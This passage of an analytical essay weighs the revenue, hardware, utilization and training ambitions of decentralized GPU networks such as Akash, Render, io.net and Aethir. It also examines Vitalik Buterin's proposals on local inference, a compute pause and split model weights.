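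Pooled consumer GPUs, however, would keep running. A 99% cut at the end of 2025 would have left about 157,000 of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If six gaming cards do the work of one H100, a network of a million cards would add about 167,000, more than doubling what was left. After a 90% cut, which would have left 1.57 million, the same network would add only about 11%.

The network would also be less useful for training than for inference. Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for training across 10,000 sites would be larger for a million cards in separate homes, so for training they would be equivalent to fewer than 28,000 H100s. Inference has no such penalty as long as the model fits on each card. During a pause, the network would therefore do little to help someone train a stronger AI, but it could run many copies of an existing one. It might also grow quickly, since a pause would raise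 the price of computing and marketplaces are designed to attract idle cards when prices are high.

Dispersed ownership would also make the rules for industrial chips harder to enforce. Buterin suggests random inspections, which are simpler in a few hundred large data centres than among thousands of small owners, who could tamper with their chips unobserved. Chips sold before the scheme began would lack the component. Signatures alone could cut the world's industrial AI computing power by 90% only after chips with it supplied at least 90% of that power.

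### The dispute over local inference

Buterin promotes local inference more actively than any other form of decentralized AI. In January 2026 he called for people to regain control over their computing. io.net's chief executive replied that personal hardware is too weak for serious AI, which would leave a role for networks that rent out stronger machines.

Three months later, Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, described his own attempt to run AI locally. He feared that people were getting used to feeding their entire lives to cloud AI just as encrypted messaging had begun to improve their privacy. He tested Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, on three machines. The 35-billion-parameter version produced 90 word fragments a second on a laptop with a high-end Nvidia GPU, and 51 and 60 on the other two machines. He finds anything below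 50 too slow. The 122-billion-parameter version did not fit on the Nvidia laptop and ran at 18 and 22 word fragments a second on the others.

The smaller model handled common tasks well. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first try, and Buterin judges that laptops can already handle transcription, summaries and translation. But the smaller model repeatedly failed at a difficult cryptographic programming task, which Anthropic's model Claude then completed on the first try. The smaller model also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. Buterin concludes that local AI is far from powerful enough for many of the tasks he cares about most.

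So he largely concedes io.net's point about hardware, but draws a different conclusion from it. He would keep a local model in control and have it query a stronger remote model when necessary, revealing as little as possible. The local model would first remove private details from the query. A cryptographic proof would show that the user is entitled to the service without revealing who the user is or linking one query to the next. The query would travel through a mixnet, a chain of relays that hides where a message came from. The remote model would run in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that Akash has begun to offer. Buterin warns that people break such hardware "all the time", but thinks it still greatly reduces leaks.

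At the end of the essay, Buterin contrasts the future he wants with AI controlled by corporations and with carelessly built local AI that is open to attack. He hopes more people will build secure, private, open-source tools for users' own machines. His plan does not include compute marketplaces, where people rent computers from strangers. For those who cannot afford a suitable laptop, he recommends buying one powerful computer with a group of friends and connecting to it remotely. The friends would share hardware much as a marketplace's users do, but with people they already trust and without a token.

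A marketplace could still help someone following Buterin's plan by running a published model too large for a laptop, and a supplier with protected hardware could keep the questions private. But a marketplace could not have replaced Claude for the cryptographic problem, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Buterin's privacy measures would also work with a hyperscaler or an AI company if it accepted anonymous requests.

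### The argument in late 2026

In his latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects to a plan defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which responsible companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this functionally the same as openly nationalistic plans to dominate AI, because in each case a group that trusts itself accelerates to stay ahead of people it distrusts. He claims only "medium confidence" in his argument.

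His alternatives still combine wider access with stronger defences. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he wants defensive capabilities in more organizations, broader access to models with published weights, and split weights for some models. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight to these proposals.

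Splitting weights may be the part of Buterin's thinking that decentralized networks fit best. If splitting weights means that no single party holds a complete model, Pluralis already does something similar by dividing models among its contributors. Contributors could then shut a model down by withdrawing their parts, which would be the sort of kill switch Buterin hoped for in 2024. This would work only if enough of them gave up their payments and nobody had secretly assembled a full copy.

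## What the networks have earned and trained

The investors' case depends on customer payments growing until suppliers no longer rely on token emissions. So far, the payments that outsiders can check are small. Akash and Render each collected a little over $300,000 from customers in the 30 days to early December 2026, according to DefiLlama, a site that compiles payments recorded on blockchains. io.net and Aethir report much more, but outsiders can't check those figures.

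| Network | Customer revenue | Hardware | Utilization | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | $314,304 in the 30 days to early December 2026 | 334 GPUs on average, first quarter of 2026 | 25% or 34% of GPUs, first quarter of 2026 | Payments visible on the blockchain; hardware figures compiled by Messari |
| Render | $315,226 in the 30 days to early December 2026 | Up to 5,600 active GPU nodes | No reliable figure | 95% of each payment visible on the blockchain; reported hardware count |
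| io.net | More than $20 million a year, early 2025 | More than 300,000 GPUs, early 2026 | No reliable figure | Company claims |
| Aethir | $127.8 million in 2025 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Company claim |

### Akash's $5 million

Akash announced that in the first 90 days of 2026 it had crossed "an all-time high of $5 million in compute spend". Javed, who wrote the announcement for Akash, also calls the sum "all-time compute spend", meaning everything customers have spent since the network opened. Daodu reports it as a record quarter, as the first phrase suggests.

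The company's annual figures support the second reading. Customers spent $1.38 million in 2024 and $3.15 million in 2025, according to Javed's *2025 Year in Review*, so $5 million in a single quarter would have exceeded both years combined. Adding about $250,000 for the first quarter of 2026 brings the total to $4.79 million, which leaves only about $210,000 to have come from the years before 2024 for the total to reach $5 million.

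Akash's lease revenue fell 45% in that quarter, from $460,510 in the last quarter of 2025 to $253,250, according to Messari figures in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. BlockEden.xyz (2026) gives $851,700 for the third quarter of 2025, which would mean a fall of 70% in half a year. Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report* credits the company's new inference service, AkashML, with raising demand and revenue. If AkashML did raise revenue, Akash lost more elsewhere than the service brought in.

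New leases rose by 27% to 43,540, but revenue per new lease was $5.82, compared with $25.03 for 2025 as a whole. On average, customers rented 84 of the network's 334 GPUs, and both numbers had fallen by more than half in three months. MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026) suggests that suppliers may have found better offers elsewhere. If so, a GPU shortage can hurt a marketplace as well as help it, because suppliers are free to leave.

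The low revenue fits the low GPU count. Eighty-four GPUs running throughout the quarter provide about 181,000 GPU-hours. If all the lease revenue came from GPUs, customers paid an average of $1.40 per GPU-hour, between Carpinito's marketplace prices for an A100 and an H100.

Akash's utilization is less certain. Messari's averages of 84 GPUs rented out of 334 available give a rate of 25%, but its published rate is 33.7%. Its rate for ordinary processors doesn't match its averages either, so Messari may be averaging daily rates. Akash reported 60% for GPUs in 2025, and the description of a talk by Osuri at ICML, a machine-learning conference, put utilization at about 70%. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more business. Customers rented 21% fewer ordinary processors in early 2026, but utilization rose from 17.7% to 26.1% because suppliers withdrew an even larger share of them.

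Akash has since recovered. DefiLlama's figure for the latest 30 days is higher than Messari's for the whole first quarter. At that rate, Akash would bring in about $3.8 million a year, a fifth more than in 2025.

### Render's $38 million month

Rangdhol (2026), in *Passive Income or Power Play?*, credits Render with an estimated $38 million in January 2026. The article appeared on 15 January but quotes an analysis dated February. According to DefiLlama, Render's customers paid $126,835 in January, about 1/300 of the estimate. Syndica's *Deep Dive* gives $121,000, which matches the value of the tokens that Render burned.

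These figures come from Render's burn-and-mint payments. For each job, the network burns tokens worth 95% of the price, and the other 5% goes off-chain to OTOY, the company that created the token. DefiLlama divides the burn by 0.95 to estimate what customers paid. For July 2025, when the network burned $208,107 worth of tokens, the estimate is about $219,000.

Token emissions are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Even at $2 a token, nearly double the price in December 2026, $38 million would require issuing 19 million tokens in one month, and Render can issue only about 82 million more in total. The same article reports $15 million for Akash in January, three times what its customers had spent in the network's history.

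Render's best month since June 2025 was October 2026, when customers paid $834,203. That was about a third of its revenue for the twelve months to November, and payments fell to $223,839 the next month. According to Render Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the network issues more tokens than it burns during its ramp-up stage, so token holders are covering part of the suppliers' income.

Render is adding hardware much faster than it is gaining customers. Disruption Banking reports that the network has had up to 5,600 active GPU nodes. In April 2026, token holders approved adding Salad, a service that runs on about 60,000 idle gaming PCs, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). Salad projected first-year revenue of about $4.3 million, or 20 cents a day for each PC. That averages about $358,000 a month. Since the vote, Render's total customer payments have exceeded that amount in only one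 month.

### Claims from io.net and Aethir

io.net has reported annualized revenue of more than $20 million, a figure that Own Your Mind, an unofficial site that grades crypto projects, lists alongside rapid growth in early 2025. io.net has also claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs. Together, the two claims imply revenue of about $67 per GPU per year. At $0.75 an hour, the marketplace price of an A100, customers would be renting each GPU for 89 hours a year, or 1% of the time. Gaming cards cost less, but even at ten cents an hour each would be busy for less than 8% of the year. Either most of these GPUs sit idle or many are not really available.

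In 2024, io.net faced reports of falsified GPUs. Any network that rewards suppliers for listing hardware gives them a reason to list hardware they don't have. Own Your Mind still considers io.net's GPU count inflated, although this is a grader's judgement, not an audit. io.net now offers protected environments on H100s and newer Nvidia chips, but checking individual chips does not confirm the network's total.

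There is better evidence that io.net has paying customers. Syndica reports that it spent $217,000 of its revenue buying back its own tokens in January 2026. If its annual revenue is $20 million, that would be 13% of a month's revenue. MEXC reports that one business contract brings in about $650,000 a month, which would be 39% of revenue at the same rate.

Aethir claims $127.8 million in revenue for 2025, about 40 times what Akash's customers spent that year. To earn that much at $2 an hour, the marketplace price of an H100, Aethir would have had to rent out about 7,300 H100s day and night. That is plausible for a large business, but confirming it would require customer contracts or audited accounts that show how much customers paid in money and whether Aethir counts token rewards as revenue. Rangdhol's estimate of $55 million for January 2026 doesn't support the claim, because it is five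 times the monthly average implied by Aethir's own figure and comes from the same article as Render's $38 million.

### Other clouds and the forecasts

Runpod is a useful comparison because it also rents out other people's hardware. *What Does Runpod Do?* (Sean, 2026) explains that the GPUs sit in partners' data centres. Sacra's *RunPod* estimates that the company's annualized revenue grew from $100 million at the end of 2025 to $325 million in September 2026, so customers are willing to rent GPUs through a company that doesn't own them. Akash and Render were far behind Runpod in 2025, while Aethir was ahead if its claim is true.

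The GPU cloud company CoreWeave had revenue of $5.13 billion in 2025, according to Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda* (2026). That was more than 1,600 times Akash's total for the year. Investors valued CoreWeave at about 12 times its annual revenue. In December 2026, Render's tokens were worth about 220 times its customers' annual payments, although a token is not a share in a company and gives no direct claim on profits.

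The hyperscalers are larger still. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google kept their 67% share of the $168 billion cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, they averaged nearly $38 billion each in revenue from AI and other cloud services. Render's customers paid about $516,000 in the same quarter.

These sums are far smaller than the market forecasts. The four networks had revenue of about $154 million in 2025, if every company claim is accurate and Render's payments for the last seven months are scaled up to a full year. The Business Research Company's broader estimate of the 2025 market was $7.12 billion, 46 times as much. To reach the $39.5 billion that BlockEden.xyz quotes for 2033, the four networks would have to double their revenue every year for eight years. Without Aethir's unconfirmed claim, the other three would have to multiply their revenue by two and a half every year. Other networks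 could contribute, but both rates are far above the 14% annual growth in the forecast.

### How much of the work is AI

The revenue totals do not separate AI from other work. Akash also hosts websites, game servers and blockchain nodes. Even a lease for an AI agent may cover only an ordinary processor, because the agent can send requests to a model running elsewhere.

AkashML gives the clearest sign of real AI use. It runs published language models on Akash's GPUs and reaches customers partly through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among competing suppliers. According to Javed, it processed 1.7 billion tokens (word fragments) a day there in early 2026, more than the internet company Cloudflare did. index.vn reports almost 120 billion tokens for April and a daily record of 6.58 billion.

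Akash quoted prices of $2 to $4 per million word fragments in late 2025. At those prices, April's volume would have brought in $240,000 to $480,000. Even the low end would roughly match the network's entire lease revenue in the first quarter. Prices vary by model, so the real sum may have been much smaller, but inference is probably still a substantial part of Akash's recent business.

Render's published output suggests that its GPUs are used for graphics. Own Your Mind reports that they had rendered about 69 million frames, with 35% of the volume in 2025, and considers the network's move into AI late. Rangdhol writes that AI had replaced graphics as Render's main work, but gives no breakdown. Aethir's reported customers include game studios as well as AI laboratories.

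### Training over the internet

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, is the most ambitious example of training on a token network. Covenant AI trained it through Templar, a network on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays tokens for AI work. Epoch AI reviewed the field in December 2025, while the run was under way. Templar was the largest active training network that it found, but a leading AI data centre could do about 300 times as much computing in the same time.

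The run uses SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo's infrequent updates with heavy compression. Each site sends only some of the changes to its copy of the model, using few bits for each number. Developers using such methods often save the unsent changes and add them to a later update, which limits the damage to the model.

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 word fragments per parameter. For Covenant-72B, that would be 1.4 trillion word fragments and about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. This would put it near the top of the range Epoch AI gives for the largest earlier runs, which used about a thousandth of the computing behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

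Decentralized training does not seem to ruin a model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way on a trillion tokens of text, and Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time that took a similar amount of computing to train. Both were far weaker than the leading models.

Epoch AI considers much larger runs technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic ways to reduce traffic. Stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Since a larger model also needs more training data, the run could use 64 times as much computing. Sending updates while the chips keep working could double the model's size again, bringing the total to about 256 times INTELLECT-1's computing. Splitting a model's layers among machines also becomes more practical as models grow, because doubling a model's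 width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Developers have not yet tested many of these methods together at scale, and Epoch AI expects some to fail.

Assembling enough hardware is the harder problem. The largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and uses two earlier projects to estimate how large decentralized training could get. Folding@home at its peak could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's specialized machines cannot train AI, but the $30 billion invested in them would pay for a data centre large enough to train a leading model.

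From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size at the end of 2025. It expects rapid growth to last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Leading models would grow almost 100-fold in that time, so decentralized runs would still be about 20 times smaller. Epoch AI therefore thinks they are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

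To stay on the 20-fold trend, developers would have needed a training run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, roughly 20 times the estimate for Covenant-72B. Prime Intellect has already moved to centralized hardware for INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement-learning project than its predecessor.

### Who gains power

Akash had an average of 58 suppliers in the first quarter of 2026, down from 63. That is many more owners than there are hyperscalers, but most have been data-centre operators, and together they had only 334 GPUs, fewer than six each on average. Even if all of these had been H100s, they would have made up 0.002% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer whom Amazon refuses could still find a machine on Akash for a small job, as Wuollet hopes, but Akash could not serve many such developers at once.

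Javed makes a related case for Homenode, arguing that GPUs in homes across several countries would keep running if someone attacked a data centre. Those GPUs could keep a small service online, but the network has too little hardware to replace a large data centre.

Many owners can also depend on one operator. io.net keeps the software that matches customers with machines closed-source, and Own Your Mind calls the network a centralized marketplace with a token. On Akash and Render, token holders vote on major changes. About 902 addresses hold 91% of Render's tokens, according to Own Your Mind. This doesn't show how many people own the tokens, because an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of people at one address. Still, customers and suppliers with few tokens have little say.

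None of this loosens the chip makers' hold. Homenode opened with three kinds of GPU, all made by Nvidia.

The networks also depend on large companies for most of the models they run. AkashML launched with models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Nvidia. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, but it started from a model Alibaba had already trained. Customers cannot make these companies release new versions of their models.

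Training models from scratch would reduce that dependence, provided the organizers publish the weights. Epoch AI thinks such projects could produce larger open models that trail the leading ones by a modest margin. The projects would also limit the reach of rules that rely on monitoring large data centres, including Buterin's compute pause.
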